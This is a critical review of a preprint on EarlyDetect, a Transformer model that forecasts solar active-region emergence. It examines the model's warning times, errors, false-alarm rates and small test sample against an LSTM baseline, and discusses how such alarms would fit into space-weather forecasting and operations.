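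This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the old and new figures agree exactly in 15 of 18 tiles, and they would not if the new rule had changed the onsets much. The new rule also doesn't seem to be stricter in practice, since 21 of the tested tiles now count as darkening, compared with 18 in 2024. Smoothing may explain the increase, because it can remove a brief interruption that would otherwise break up a four-hour fall.

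Most of the contrast comes from differences in what the studies measured. The 2024 leads include the 12-hour prediction horizon, which the new timing differences leave out. The leads of 10 and 29 hours also came from the two most successful regions, while the new figure is an average of all five. Before any deduction for delays, the five leads in the 2024 study average 14.8 hours. Subtracting the horizon shows that the forecast curves fell only about 2.8 hours early on average, or 0.4 hours if the horizon was included twice in the 36-hour lead.

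Tirona and colleagues call the +0.14 hours "synchronous detection" and conclude that the LSTM gives no real advance warning. But if the model's curve consists of 12-hour-ahead forecasts, +0.14 hours corresponds to an average warning time of 11.9 hours. Waiting for the acoustic data would use four of those hours, and confirming a four-hour fall would use another four, leaving 3.9 hours.

### 4.73, 9.24 and 12 hours

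The 4.73 hours that the preprint's abstract calls an "average advance warning time" is, by the preprint's own definition, a timing difference of −4.73 hours. On a 12-hour-ahead curve, this corresponds to an average warning time of 16.7 hours before any delays, or 8.7 hours after the same two waits. These calculations assume that every early fall in the forecast is a useful warning, including the one that came 70 hours early.

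In their discussion, Tirona and colleagues subtract four hours of processing time from the 12-hour prediction horizon, which leaves about eight, and describe the 4.73 hours as an additional tendency to be early. The same reasoning would give the LSTM nearly eight hours, yet they do not credit it with the horizon when they compare the models.

NJIT's announcement gives the published average as 9.24 hours before regions "became visible", and elsewhere rounds it to "nearly nine hours". The announcement doesn't specify whether this is a timing difference or a warning time. If the forecast curves fell 9.24 hours early, a 12-hour-ahead forecast would give 21.2 hours' warning, before subtracting any delays. If the 9.24 hours already includes the 12-hour horizon, the curves fell 2.8 hours late on average. Nobody can fairly compare the figure with the leads in the 2024 study until this is clear.

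NASA's "up to 12 hours" matches the prediction horizon, so it would apply equally to the LSTM and the three less successful Transformers.

### Accuracy of the five models

The preprint's main comparison measures error in brightness in two ways. Overall RMSE covers the whole forecast curve, including long periods when nothing happens, while emergence RMSE covers only the 24 hours after the observed onset.

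| Model | Overall RMSE | Emergence RMSE | Timing difference (hours) | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.1330 | 0.1732 | +0.14 | 184,600 |
| Standard Transformer | 0.1239 | 0.1586 | +8.27 | 5.0 million |
| Standard Transformer with Conv1D | 0.1303 | 0.1464 | +6.92 | 5.6 million |
| EarlyDetect | 0.1189 | 0.1450 | −4.73 | 5.8 million |
| EarlyDetect with Conv1D | 0.1299 | 0.1571 | +7.20 | 19.1 million |

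EarlyDetect's overall RMSE is 10.6 per cent lower than the LSTM's. The standard Transformer, which has none of the changes designed to favour early forecasts, achieves about two-thirds of that improvement. The remaining third may come from those changes or from EarlyDetect's larger network, which has twice as many layers as the standard version, according to the preprint's settings.

The group also had a more accurate LSTM than the benchmark. The benchmark has the same design as Model 8, which Kasapis and colleagues chose in 2024 over a wider version. That wider version had an RMSE of 0.110 on the same five regions, lower than EarlyDetect's 0.1189. The two studies may have scaled the data slightly differently, but Model 8's RMSE was 0.130 in the first and 0.1330 in the second, so any difference in scaling is probably small. EarlyDetect therefore improves on the LSTM that the group preferred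 for its alarms, but perhaps not on the group's best LSTM for predicting brightness.

EarlyDetect's lead in emergence RMSE is less certain. Tirona and colleagues also report the errors for each region in units of measured brightness. Averaged over the five regions, these errors are 870 for EarlyDetect, 836 for the standard Transformer, 805 for the standard Transformer with Conv1D and 1,115 for the LSTM. EarlyDetect doesn't have the lowest emergence error in any region, though it practically ties with the LSTM in AR 13183. Using the same scale for every region would not change the order of these averages, so the team probably scaled or averaged the figures differently in the main table.

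None of the models follows the brightness closely during emergence. The preprint's appendix includes R², which compares a model's squared error with that of a flat line at the average brightness for the same 24 hours. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one only as accurate as the flat line. All five models have negative averages in all five regions, ranging from −0.7 to −36. The flat line is calculated from brightness values that the models don't have when they make their forecasts, and a tile that barely darkens can produce a very low score. Even so, the forecasts are more useful as a sign that darkening is coming than as a prediction of how it will proceed.

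### Thirteen hours or eight

Tirona and colleagues report that the early-detection design moved the average forecast from 8.27 hours late to 4.73 hours early, a gain of 13 hours. But another table in the preprint lists the standard Transformer as only 3.71 hours late, which reduces the gain to 8.4 hours. The results for individual tiles support the smaller gain, since averaging them by region and then over the five regions gives 3.71 hours late for the standard Transformer and 4.73 hours early for EarlyDetect.

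At +8.27 hours, the standard Transformer would give 3.7 hours' warning, which is less than the four-hour wait for acoustic data. At +3.71 hours, it would give 8.3 hours' warning, with 4.3 left after the wait. The conclusion that its forecasts are "operationally useless" therefore depends heavily on the larger figure.

Even the 8.4-hour gain may come largely from EarlyDetect's loss, which favours early forecasts. Tirona and colleagues credit the improvement almost entirely to the new loss and the attention biases, but they changed both at once, along with the pooling and the size of the network. Training the LSTM with EarlyDetect's loss instead of ordinary squared error would help show how much the loss contributes. If the LSTM's forecasts also moved several hours earlier, most of the gain would come from the loss rather than the Transformer's ability to connect distant hours.

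The model comparison includes no simple benchmark, such as an alarm triggered when magnetic flux begins to rise. Such an alarm might do well, because flux rises before the surface darkens in most of the dataset's regions. Without such a benchmark, it is hard to tell how much any of the five networks improves on watching a magnetic map.

### Computing cost

The Transformers need far more computation than the LSTM. Tirona and colleagues found that one pass through EarlyDetect takes 46.8 billion arithmetic operations and 661 megabytes of memory, compared with 0.69 billion and 55.5 megabytes for the LSTM. EarlyDetect takes only about two and a half times as long, 7.1 milliseconds against 2.8, because graphics processors can carry out many of a Transformer's operations at once.

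The extra computation would hardly matter in practice. About 1,800 tiles of the size used here would cover the whole visible hemisphere, and EarlyDetect could process them one at a time in about 13 seconds for each hourly update. The version with Conv1D, which takes 153 billion operations and 11.8 milliseconds per pass, would also be fast enough.

### Where Conv1D hurt and where it helped

Adding the convolutional filter to EarlyDetect increased both kinds of error and moved the average predicted onset from 4.73 hours early to 7.20 hours late. The preprint describes this as a 13-hour deterioration, but the figures differ by 11.9 hours. The team attributes the worse results to over-smoothing, and Tirona told NJIT that the filter was "detrimental in almost every case."

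Some of the results fit that explanation. Of the 21 tiles that darkened, EarlyDetect missed one without the filter and four with it, and the standard Transformer's misses rose in the same way. The filter also reduced EarlyDetect's false alarms from three to one. If the filter makes the forecast curve smoother, fewer falls will be steep enough to meet the onset rule, whether real or not.

Almost all of the 11.9-hour change comes from two regions, AR 11698 and AR 13165. In AR 11698, the forecasts for two tiles fell 41 and 70 hours early without the filter, and 12 and 15 hours late with it. The filter removed useful information if the early falls were responses to real precursors, but it removed false alarms if they were responses to noise. In the second case, the change in the average would not be a real loss of warning time. Counting how often EarlyDetect forecasts similar falls during long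 quiet periods would help to show which explanation is right.

In the other three regions, the filter had much less effect on EarlyDetect's timing. It made the average forecast about an hour earlier in AR 11726 and about three hours later in AR 13183, and left it almost unchanged in AR 13179. In AR 13183, where the brightness fell smoothly, both designs had later forecasts and larger errors with the filter than without it. These results contradict the suggestion in Tirona and colleagues' own discussion that the filter was beneficial there.

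The filter reduced the emergence error of both the standard Transformer and EarlyDetect in three of the five regions. According to the main table, it also made the standard Transformer's forecasts 1.4 hours earlier. But the tile results indicate that this model's timing difference without the filter was +3.71 hours, in which case the filter made its forecasts 3.2 hours later.

Training also discouraged late forecasts less strongly in the version of EarlyDetect with the filter. The timing weight was 0.2 with the filter and 0.4 without it, and the attention bias was 0.1 with the filter and 0.3 without it. The filtered version's late forecasts may therefore result as much from these settings as from any smoothing.

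## How far five test regions support the result

EarlyDetect's average timing difference of −4.73 hours comes from five active regions with very different results. The forecast was more than a day early for one region and 17 hours late for another.

### Results by region

For each region, Tirona and colleagues averaged the timing differences of the tiles that darkened. Negative numbers mean the forecast time was too early. The last column and bottom row of this table are calculated from their figures.

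| Test region | EarlyDetect (hours) | LSTM (hours) | EarlyDetect minus LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR 11698 | −9.75 | +23.00 | −32.75 |
| AR 11726 | −9.40 | −8.60 | −0.80 |
| AR 13165 | −26.25 | −20.75 | −5.50 |
| AR 13179 | +17.00 | +0.67 | +16.33 |
| AR 13183 | +4.75 | +7.50 | −2.75 |
| Average | −4.73 | +0.36 | −5.09 |

(The LSTM's average here is slightly different from the +0.14 hours in the preprint's main comparison. The preprint contains both figures.)

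The early average depends on AR 13165. Without it, EarlyDetect's forecasts for the other four regions fell 0.65 hours late on average.

A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much the average might change with other regions. The five results have a standard deviation s of 16.4 hours. For n = 5, the 95 per cent interval is

mean ± 2.78 s/√n = −4.73 ± 20.3 hours,

or from about 25 hours early to 16 hours late. This calculation treats the regions as a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a loose assumption with only five of them. As an average warning time, that is anywhere from 37 hours before the surface darkens to 4 hours after, with no allowance yet for processing delays. Five regions are too few to show whether EarlyDetect's forecasts tend to fall early or late.

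If the average and the spread stayed the same, it would take about 50 test regions for the interval to exclude zero. SolARED has 50 regions, 46 of them good enough to use. The team could still test on nearly that many through cross-validation, which means retraining the model several times, each time leaving out a different group of regions and testing on that group.

Tirona and colleagues present their results by region to check that outliers did not cause the improvement. They report that EarlyDetect's median was −9.40 hours and that it was early in 60 per cent of the regions, compared with 40 per cent for the LSTM. That is a difference of one region, three compared with two. A model equally likely to be early or late would be early in at least three of five regions half the time. The median is the result for AR 11726, where all five models were between 6 and 11 hours early, so it reflects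 that region at least as much as EarlyDetect's design.

EarlyDetect's advantage over the LSTM depends on a different region, AR 11698. Without that region, EarlyDetect's forecasts came 1.8 hours later than the LSTM's on average. Within AR 11698, the two models had identical timing in two of the four tiles. In the other two, the LSTM's forecasts were 8 and 12 hours late, while EarlyDetect's were 41 and 70 hours early.

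EarlyDetect failed most clearly on AR 13179. Its forecast was meant to come 12 hours ahead but was 17 hours late, so it came five hours after the surface had begun to darken. The other three Transformers were also late, by 13 to 21 hours, while the LSTM was almost exactly on time. Tirona and colleagues attribute the delays to shallow or ambiguous signs of emergence. However, the region grew to 380 millionths of the solar hemisphere, the second-largest area among the five.

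Another reason to test on new regions is that these five have been used repeatedly. Kasapis and colleagues had already used them in choosing the LSTM benchmark and the darkening threshold, and EarlyDetect then performed best of four Transformers on the same five. When a team compares several models on so few regions, one model can score best partly by luck.

Readers cannot apply any of these checks to the average of 9.24 hours because NJIT published it without results for each region or the number of regions tested.

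### Results by tile

EarlyDetect raised an alarm for 20 of the 21 tiles that darkened in the five test regions, meaning that its forecast met the onset rule for those 20. The LSTM raised alarms for the same tiles. These counts come from the preprint's tile results. Warning times are based on the 12-hour horizon, with no deduction for delays.

| Timing of the forecast fall | Warning time (hours) | EarlyDetect | LSTM |
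|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 70 hours early | 39 to 82 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 to 12 hours early | 18 to 24 | 1 | 3 |
| On time | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 11 hours late | 1 to 11 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 hours late or more | none | 5 | 4 |

Each model gave seven early alarms, one on-time alarm and twelve late ones. The median alarm was 3 hours late for EarlyDetect and 4 hours late for the LSTM. EarlyDetect's average is better because its early alarms were much earlier than the LSTM's.

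Comparing the models tile by tile gives a similar result. EarlyDetect's forecast came before the LSTM's in ten tiles, after it in six and at the same hour in four. If neither model tended to be earlier, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would happen by chance nearly half the time. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because neighbouring tiles often record the same emergence.

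The tile that darkens first matters most to a forecaster, because the region is already visible by the time the others follow. Kasapis and colleagues identified that tile for each region in their 2024 study. In the order of the first table, EarlyDetect's forecasts for those five tiles were 41 hours early, on time, 2 hours late, 16 hours late and 5 hours late. The LSTM's were 8 hours late, 3 hours late, 12 hours early, on time and 7 hours late. The median was 2 hours late for EarlyDetect and 3 hours late for the LSTM.

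One of the late results may not be an emergence alarm. Both models were 61 hours late in tile 50 of AR 11698, which lies between the region's two sunspot groups. In 2024, Kasapis and colleagues classed this tile as quiet and counted the LSTM's alarm there as false. Tirona and colleagues class it as darkening, so the alarm, probably the same one, now counts as a very late success. Leaving out this one tile would have moved EarlyDetect's average for AR 11698 from 10 hours early to 33.

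### A forecast that falls 70 hours early

EarlyDetect's earliest alarm was in tile 51 of AR 11698, where the forecast curve began to fall 70 hours before the surface began to darken. The model had issued that part of the forecast 12 hours earlier, 82 hours before the darkening began.

Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. It predicted that the tile would be darkening 12 hours later, but the tile did not start to darken for nearly three more days. A forecaster who acted on the alarm would have seen no change on the surface for most of that time, and might well have dismissed the alarm before the region appeared.

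Tirona and colleagues interpret such falls differently. They describe a characteristic dip in EarlyDetect's forecasts before the main fall, which they interpret as an early sign of an emerging region. Their examples are this tile, tile 49 of the same region and tile 31 of AR 13165. All three tiles eventually darkened, which is some evidence for their view. But 82 hours is longer than the one to three days reported for the f-mode, itself a disputed precursor, and much longer than the lead time of most other acoustic signals.

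Some early alarms would also occur by chance. EarlyDetect raised false alarms in three quiet tiles over about 79 tile-days of testing (one tile-day is one tile observed for one day). If each of the 21 darkening tiles had two or three quiet days at the start of its test, the same rate would produce about two early alarms unrelated to the coming emergence. That would not explain all seven, but it could explain some of the most extreme ones, which affect the average most.

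The average changes greatly if alarms more than 24 hours early do not count as detections. EarlyDetect's other 14 alarms were 11.5 hours late on average, which leaves half an hour's warning before accounting for any delays. The same rule excludes four of the LSTM's alarms, and its other 16 were 8 hours late on average.

This probably underrates EarlyDetect, because the preprint records only the first fall in each forecast. After an early dip, the model may still have predicted the main fall at the right time. A better test would set a limit on how early an alarm can be, match every predicted fall to an observed one within that limit and count the rest as false. It would also help to examine the measurements behind the dips, as Kasapis and colleagues did for two of the LSTM's false alarms. They plotted the acoustic power and magnetic flux in each tile next to the forecast.

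### False alarms and a missed tile

EarlyDetect raised false alarms in 3 of the 14 quiet tiles, and the LSTM in 1. With so few tiles, EarlyDetect's true rate could be from about 5 to 51 per cent. The difference between the models could also be chance. If they were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60 per cent of the time.

All three of EarlyDetect's false alarms were in the last of the seven scored tiles in a row, next to a tile that darkened. Kasapis and colleagues attribute similar errors by the LSTM to its processing each tile separately, since disturbances in acoustic power can drift in from a neighboring tile. If EarlyDetect's false alarms have the same cause, it detected a region that was really emerging but placed it in the wrong tile.

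EarlyDetect avoided the LSTM's one false alarm, in tile 43 of AR 13179. The flux there rose slowly and acoustic power between 3 and 5 mHz fluctuated strongly, but the brightness hardly changed. Both models missed the darkening of tile 48 in AR 11698, another tile that the 2024 study had classed as quiet. Neither model missed a whole region, but EarlyDetect's alarms for AR 13179 all came too late to give any warning.

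### Tests only where a region emerged

Every patch of the Sun in the test contained an emerging region, and the team chose the row of tiles that crossed it. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model times an emergence, but it shows much less about how often the model would raise an alarm where no region is emerging.

Leka and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of travel times by using control sites. In *Helioseismology of Pre-Emerging Active Regions I*, they explain that controls should match the emerging regions' magnetic surroundings as well as their date and position, because the disc is crowded with active regions and their remains around solar maximum. A network tested without such controls might have learned to recognise the kind of place where regions emerge without being able to tell when one is coming.

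Suitable controls already exist. *Average motion of emerging solar active region polarities I* (Schunker 2019) lists a control region for each emerging region in an SDO/HMI survey, and gives the differences in date and viewing angle between the two. Running EarlyDetect on such pairs would show whether it raises more alarms before an emergence than in a similar place where no region emerges.

The team could also learn more from the five patches it already has. The test scored seven of the 63 usable tiles in each patch, leaving 280 unscored. Most of these are quiet, since no region in the 2024 study spread over more than ten tiles. Tirona and colleagues note that the trained model can run on any row, so the team could count the model's false alarms in these tiles without new observations or retraining.

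Even then, the test would leave out some conditions that a working system would face every day. Old regions would decay and drift through the tiles. Small regions would emerge without ever reaching the area of 200 millionths of the hemisphere required for SolARED, and someone would have to decide whether an alarm for one of them was correct. Many tiles would be near the edge of the disc, where the measurements are worse.

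### A base rate for the whole disc

False alarms matter because emergence is rare. Barnes and colleagues call the chance that a region will emerge at a random point on the disc within a day "extremely small". A model applied to the whole disc would therefore have far more opportunities for false alarms than for correct ones.

NOAA numbered roughly 0.8 new sunspot regions a day in 2013, when the Sun was near its maximum. This estimate is based on two regions in the list that Kasapis and colleagues used, AR 11640, first recorded on 1 January, and AR 11928, first recorded on 18 December. Fewer regions emerged on the visible disc, because some of those numbered had formed on the far side and rotated into view.

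Suppose that r regions emerge each day, that the model detects all of them with one alarm each, and that it raises f false alarms per tile per day across N tiles. The share of alarms that are real is then

r / (r + Nf).

N is about 1,800 for the visible hemisphere. EarlyDetect raised three false alarms in 79 tile-days, a rate of f = 0.038 per tile-day, and the LSTM raised one, a rate of 0.013. The lower two rates in the table are hypothetical.

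| False alarms per tile per day | False alarms per day on the whole disc | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038 (EarlyDetect in the test) | 68 | 1.2% |
| 0.013 (LSTM in the test) | 23 | 3.4% |
| 0.004 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.0004 | 0.7 | 53% |

At EarlyDetect's false-alarm rate in the test, a forecaster would get more than 80 false alarms for every new region. For half the alarms to be real, the model could raise only one false alarm per tile about every six years.

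This is an illustration, and the real rate could be much lower, because the three false alarms all came from tiles beside an emerging region. Of the 14 quiet tiles, five had no darkening neighbour, and EarlyDetect raised no alarm in any of them over a combined 28 tile-days. That is encouraging, but it is too little data to tell whether EarlyDetect would be a nearly perfect warning system or a useless one. A model with a true rate of 0.1 false alarms per tile per day would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 28 tile-days, and it would raise around 180 a day across the whole disc.

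A trial on the whole disc would show which is closer to the truth. Its 1,800 tiles provide 75 tile-days of data in an hour, nearly as many as the 79 from the original test's 14 quiet tiles. About four days without a false alarm would be reasonable evidence that at least half the alarms were real. In practice, the trial should last months, because conditions on the Sun persist from one day to the next and a quiet week would make any model look good.

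### Whether the noise is worth it

Tirona and colleagues acknowledge that EarlyDetect's forecasts are volatile and call this a "necessary trade-off" for a warning system. They argue that the model is noisy because it reacts to tiny changes that smoother models miss, and that earlier detection is worth some false alarms. They also say future work must test many more regions to establish whether the approach is stable.

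Accepting false alarms is reasonable in principle, because missing a dangerous region could be far worse than checking a quiet patch, and a forecaster could often dismiss an alarm by looking at the latest magnetic map. But the preprint doesn't estimate how many alarms forecasters would have to check. If only 1.2 per cent of alarms were real, the benefit of an early warning would have to be more than 80 times the effort of checking one alarm to justify the checks. If 53 per cent were real, it would have to be only about twice the effort.

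It is also unclear whether a model has to be noisy to give early warning. EarlyDetect's brightness errors varied less across the tiles of AR 11726 than those of the other four models, with a standard deviation of 956 units compared with 1,764 for the supposedly smoother LSTM. Yet Tirona and colleagues cite EarlyDetect's spread in that region as an example of the trade-off between early warning and noise. The timing errors are better evidence of volatility, but they don't show that early warning requires it.

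A later model from the same group had much steadier timing. Dogan and colleagues forecast magnetic flux in the same five regions, and their network's alarms came between 1 and 18 hours before the flux rose in each of 14 tiles. Its average error against a perfect 12-hour forecast was about 6 hours, compared with 23 for EarlyDetect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a rise in flux may be easier to time than a fall in brightness, and the later network also raised false alarms. Still, large timing errors seem avoidable with these regions and this kind of data.

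A fairer comparison would set both models to the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold of 0.01 per hour makes any model raise alarms sooner and more often. The team could adjust the threshold separately for each model until both raised, say, one false alarm per thousand tile-days, then compare their warning times. If EarlyDetect still warned earlier than the LSTM, its sensitivity would reflect better use of the data. Otherwise, the LSTM with a lower threshold could do the same job.

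## From a warning of emergence to a warning of a storm

If an EarlyDetect alarm is correct, a forecaster knows where a new active region will appear, but a storm at Earth is still several steps away. The region has to grow and erupt, and the eruption has to throw out plasma that hits Earth with its magnetic field pointing the right way. Most regions never cause a storm, and those that do usually take days.

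### From a new region to an eruption

While a region grows, the arrangement of its magnetic field matters as well as the amount. Flares tend to start along polarity inversion lines, where field pointing out of the Sun meets field pointing in. Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Surya*, call strong, sheared inversion lines robust precursors of eruptions. In a sheared line, the field runs along the line instead of straight across it. EarlyDetect can't take this arrangement into account because the unsigned flux in SolARED doesn't distinguish polarity.

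The same paper's results can be used to estimate how many regions ever produce a strong flare. Surya is a large solar model from NASA and IBM, and its developers tested whether it could predict a class M or X flare within the next 24 hours. They published three scores, which all depend on how common the flares were, what share of them the model predicted and how often it raised false alarms. Solving for these unknowns shows that a strong flare followed about 11 per cent of the observations in the test. The scores of a second model in the comparison give the same figure.

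NOAA's numbering ran from AR 11158 in February 2011 to AR 13183 in January 2023, an average of 0.47 new regions a day. If each day with a strong flare involved a different region, there would be 0.11 flaring regions a day, or about 23 per cent of new regions. This is a rough upper limit, which assumes that the test period was typical of the solar cycle and that two regions seldom flared strongly on the same day. The true share is probably well below it, because an active region can flare day after day, as AR4366 did. Far fewer regions produce X-class flares, because these are much rarer than M-class flares.

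The surface at AR 11158 began to darken at about 05:00 on 11 February 2011. An M6.6 flare followed two and a half days later, and an X2.2 flare after almost four. Forecasters could watch the region for about 93 hours before its strongest flare. A perfect 12-hour emergence forecast would have added about four hours, for a total of 97, because the acoustic data would have been delayed by four hours and confirming the fall would have taken another four. The extra time would matter more for a region that erupted within hours of appearing.

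### From an eruption to Earth

High-energy particles from an eruption can reach Earth within tens of minutes. A coronal mass ejection takes much longer. Its travel time is roughly

t = d / v,

where d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, and v is the ejection's average speed. At 500 kilometres per second the journey takes three and a half days, at 1,000 it takes 42 hours, and at 2,500, which is close to the fastest on record, it takes about 17. Roy and colleagues use a travel time of four days in their forecasts of the solar wind, the stream of particles that constantly leaves the Sun. That figure would be far too long for a fast ejection.

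Many ejections miss Earth. Forecasters judge their direction and speed using coronagraphs, instruments that block the Sun's bright disc so that the faint cloud around it is visible. An electricity company therefore often has a day or more of notice after an eruption, even without a forecast of emergence.

Forecasting emergence doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how strong the storm will be, which remains until the cloud is close to Earth. A cloud whose magnetic field points south can link up with the Earth's field and transfer much more energy than one whose field points north. Spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, on the side facing the Sun, measure the field's direction as the cloud passes them. A cloud travelling at 1,000 kilometres per second reaches Earth about 25 minutes later.

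A strong storm makes the magnetic field at the ground change quickly, which drives currents through power lines and transformers. NASA (2025) warns that storms can cause unexpected surges in power grids and weaken communication signals. Roy and colleagues add that storms can disrupt GPS, aircraft navigation, and services that rely on precise timing, such as financial transactions.

### How forecasters predict flares today

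At NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center, flare forecasts start from the regions already visible. Forecasters classify each region by the size, shape and spread of its sunspots, and by how its magnetic polarities are mixed. They take historical flare rates for similar regions and adjust them for the region's recent growth and activity. They then publish the chances of M-class and X-class flares for each of the next three days.

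A standard way to turn a historical rate into a probability is

P = 1 − exp(−μ),

where μ is the average number of flares per day from regions of that class. A rate of 0.2 gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one flare. If regions flare independently, the chance for the whole disc is

P(disc) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…,

with one factor for each region.

An emergence forecast could add a factor for a region that hasn't emerged yet. In an invented example, two visible regions have a 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a strong flare, which gives 14.5 per cent for the whole disc. EarlyDetect then raises an alarm with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the new region would have a 2 per cent chance of a strong flare on its first day. Including that region raises the total to 15.4 per cent. A change of less than one percentage point would rarely alter what a forecaster tells the public.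 The alarm would matter more if there were no other regions on the disc, but the chance of a flare would still be low.

The alarm might be more useful inside the forecast office. Kasapis and colleagues note that NOAA publishes its daily summary of regions at the end of the day in Universal Time, so a region that emerges soon after one summary won't be listed until the next one, most of a day later. An alarm could prompt someone to look at the patch sooner, though a simple alarm based on rising magnetic flux might do the same.

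IBM Research says scientists can currently tell from signs on the Sun, about an hour ahead, whether a region is likely to flare. NOAA can still issue a three-day outlook because a low probability for tomorrow is much easier to give than a warning that a particular flare is about to start. EarlyDetect's forecast comes earlier than both, before there is a visible region to assess.

### What is left of the 12 hours

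A live version of EarlyDetect couldn't use its whole 12-hour forecast because it would have to wait four hours for acoustic data. Tirona and colleagues conclude that this leaves roughly eight hours, provided that the sign of emergence appears within the forecast period. Confirming a four-hour fall would reduce the remaining time to about four hours.

Reading all 12 values from a single run, instead of following the last value from run to run, wouldn't avoid this loss. A four-hour fall must begin by about the eighth hour to fit inside the 12-hour forecast, and the four-hour data delay again reduces the warning to about four hours. An alarm can come earlier if the forecast falls too soon, but then the predicted time is wrong.

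The team could probably recover some of the delay. Magnetic maps don't need an eight-hour series, so a retrained model could combine the latest map with acoustic power from four hours earlier. Halving the velocity series to four hours would also reduce the delay to two hours, but the power values would be noisier. A series of length T separates frequencies about 1/T apart, so a band 1 mHz wide contains about 29 independent frequencies with eight hours of data and 14 with four. The random scatter in each pixel's power would therefore rise by about 41 per cent (a factor of √2). Averaging over a tile would reduce the noise in both cases, and the two hours gained might justify the noise that remains.

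Missing data would also be a problem. In the SDO magnetic series that Roy and colleagues used for Surya, 2.9 per cent of the maps between May 2010 and December 2024 were unavailable. At that rate, a 110-hour input would lack about three hours of data on average, though real gaps tend to come in clusters. Researchers can leave regions with poor data out of a study, but a live system would have to handle them, either with a tested way to fill gaps or with a rule for when to issue no forecast.

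### Covering the whole disc

At any moment, EarlyDetect would also have no full-length forecast for a third of the visible hemisphere, because it needs 110 hours of earlier measurements for each tile. A tile that has just come into view at the Sun's eastern edge has none. By the time it has 110 hours of data, the Sun has turned by about 60 degrees, and the tile is only 30 degrees from the middle of the disc.

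Shorter inputs help, as in the tests on known regions, because forecasts can start farther east. With 96 hours of data, they could start about 37 degrees east of the middle, and with 72 hours about 50 degrees. But the measurements are worse towards the edge, and a model trained on 110-hour inputs may do worse with shorter ones. The eastern side matters because regions that emerge there will face Earth for longest. A region that emerges 60 degrees west of the middle disappears from view in a little over two days, possibly before it has finished growing.

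Unlike the SolARED team, a forecaster would also have to place the patches without knowing where a region will emerge. On a fixed grid, a region could emerge where four tiles meet, and each tile would contain only part of the darkening. Overlapping patches would reduce the problem, but they would produce several forecasts for the same area, which the forecaster would have to combine. Such a system would also have to keep false alarms per tile far below the rate in the five-region test.

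EarlyDetect is not yet ready for daily use. A reasonable next step would be to run it live without acting on its alarms, storing each forecast before the outcome is known. This would test the effects of data delays and gaps as well as the model itself.

### What operators could do with the notice

NJIT's announcement doesn't describe specific measures that satellite or power companies could take. When a storm is likely, grid operators can postpone maintenance, bring lines back into service, keep more generating capacity in reserve and reduce the load on vulnerable transformers. Satellite operators can delay manoeuvres and software updates or switch off sensitive equipment. They can also track orbits more closely, because a storm heats the upper atmosphere and increases drag.

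Most of these measures cost money or interrupt a service, so the chance of a damaging storm has to be high enough to justify them. In the simplest version of this decision, an action with cost C that prevents a loss L is worth taking when

p > C / L,

where p is the probability of the loss. For an emergence alarm, p is a product of several probabilities: that the alarm is right, that the region erupts strongly, and that the eruption causes a damaging storm at Earth. If these were 50, 20 and 10 per cent, p would be 1 per cent, and the action would have to prevent losses of more than 100 times its cost. These numbers are only an illustration, and the last may well be generous.

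On that basis, an electricity company would do better to wait for a coronagraph to show an ejection heading for Earth. A storm would then be much more likely, and the company would often have a day or more to prepare. An emergence alarm could still justify a step that takes very little effort, such as asking a duty forecaster to check the patch every hour.

An early indication, even a weak one, is more useful for hazards that arrive within minutes, because radio operators and astronauts can't wait for a flare before preparing for its radiation. Spacewalk planners might also want a forecast that no new region will emerge during the next several hours. But a strong flare within a few hours is already unlikely when the disc is quiet, so tests would have to show that EarlyDetect's "all clear" was more reliable than assuming that nothing would happen.

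### The far side of the Sun

Starlust's article on NASA's announcement suggests that the approach could be especially useful for active regions on the far side of the Sun, which are hard to monitor before they rotate into view. EarlyDetect can't forecast these regions in its present form because, as Roy and colleagues note in SuryaBench, SDO observes only the side facing Earth.

Far-side forecasts are needed. If AR4366 emerged on the far side of the Sun before it rotated into view, EarlyDetect could not have given warning of it.

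Solar physicists can also find such regions using sound waves that travel through the Sun from the far side to the near side, because a strong magnetic field on the far side slightly changes the waves' timing. In *Inferring Maps of the Sun's Far-side Unsigned Magnetic Flux* (2022), Chen and co-workers explain that physicists routinely monitor far-side regions this way, using only observations of the near side. They used machine learning to convert the resulting images into maps of magnetic flux. Other models carry old near-side measurements around the Sun with its surface flows, but they can't reproduce a region that emerges or keeps growing on the far side.

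In *Polarity-Resolved Far-Side Magnetograms Based on Helioseismic Measurements*, Hamada, Jain and colleagues (2026) produced far-side maps that include polarity. This could make the maps more useful for predicting flares, since inversion lines depend on polarity. Like the flux maps, these maps show regions that have already emerged.

Applying EarlyDetect's method to the far side would require a spacecraft there to record surface velocity for days at a time. To cover frequencies up to 6 mHz, it would have to take an image at least every 83 seconds, because recording a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle. It would also have to send the data to Earth in time for a forecast.

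Far-side maps already contribute to experimental flare forecasts. AURA, the university consortium that manages the US National Solar Observatory, describes a system developed under K. D. Leka that covers the entire Sun. It combines helioseismic maps with a model of how surface flows move magnetic field, and can forecast flares from a region that has not yet rotated into view. In tests near the edge of the disc, its scores improved by at most about two standard errors, but it missed fewer flares. EarlyDetect might eventually help such a system with regions that emerge near the western edge and finish growing out of sight.

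### Surya, PINNBARDS and longer forecasts

Other systems try to look further ahead than EarlyDetect. Surya can predict images of the whole disc, while PINNBARDS reconstructs the magnetic field deep below the surface as a starting point for simulations. MagFluxLSTM, the flux-forecasting network from Dogan and colleagues, is the closest to EarlyDetect.

| System | What it forecasts | How far ahead | How its developers tested it |
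|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyDetect | Brightness of one tile | 12 hours | Five known emerging regions |
| MagFluxLSTM | Magnetic flux in one tile | 12 hours | The same five regions |
| Surya, emergence | Intensity and position of emerging regions | 24 hours | No score in the paper's main results |
| Surya, flares | Whether an M- or X-class flare will occur | 24 hours | Past observations, against two other networks |
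| PINNBARDS | Subsurface field, as a basis for simulating emergence | Weeks, as an aim | Comparison with the observed pattern of regions |

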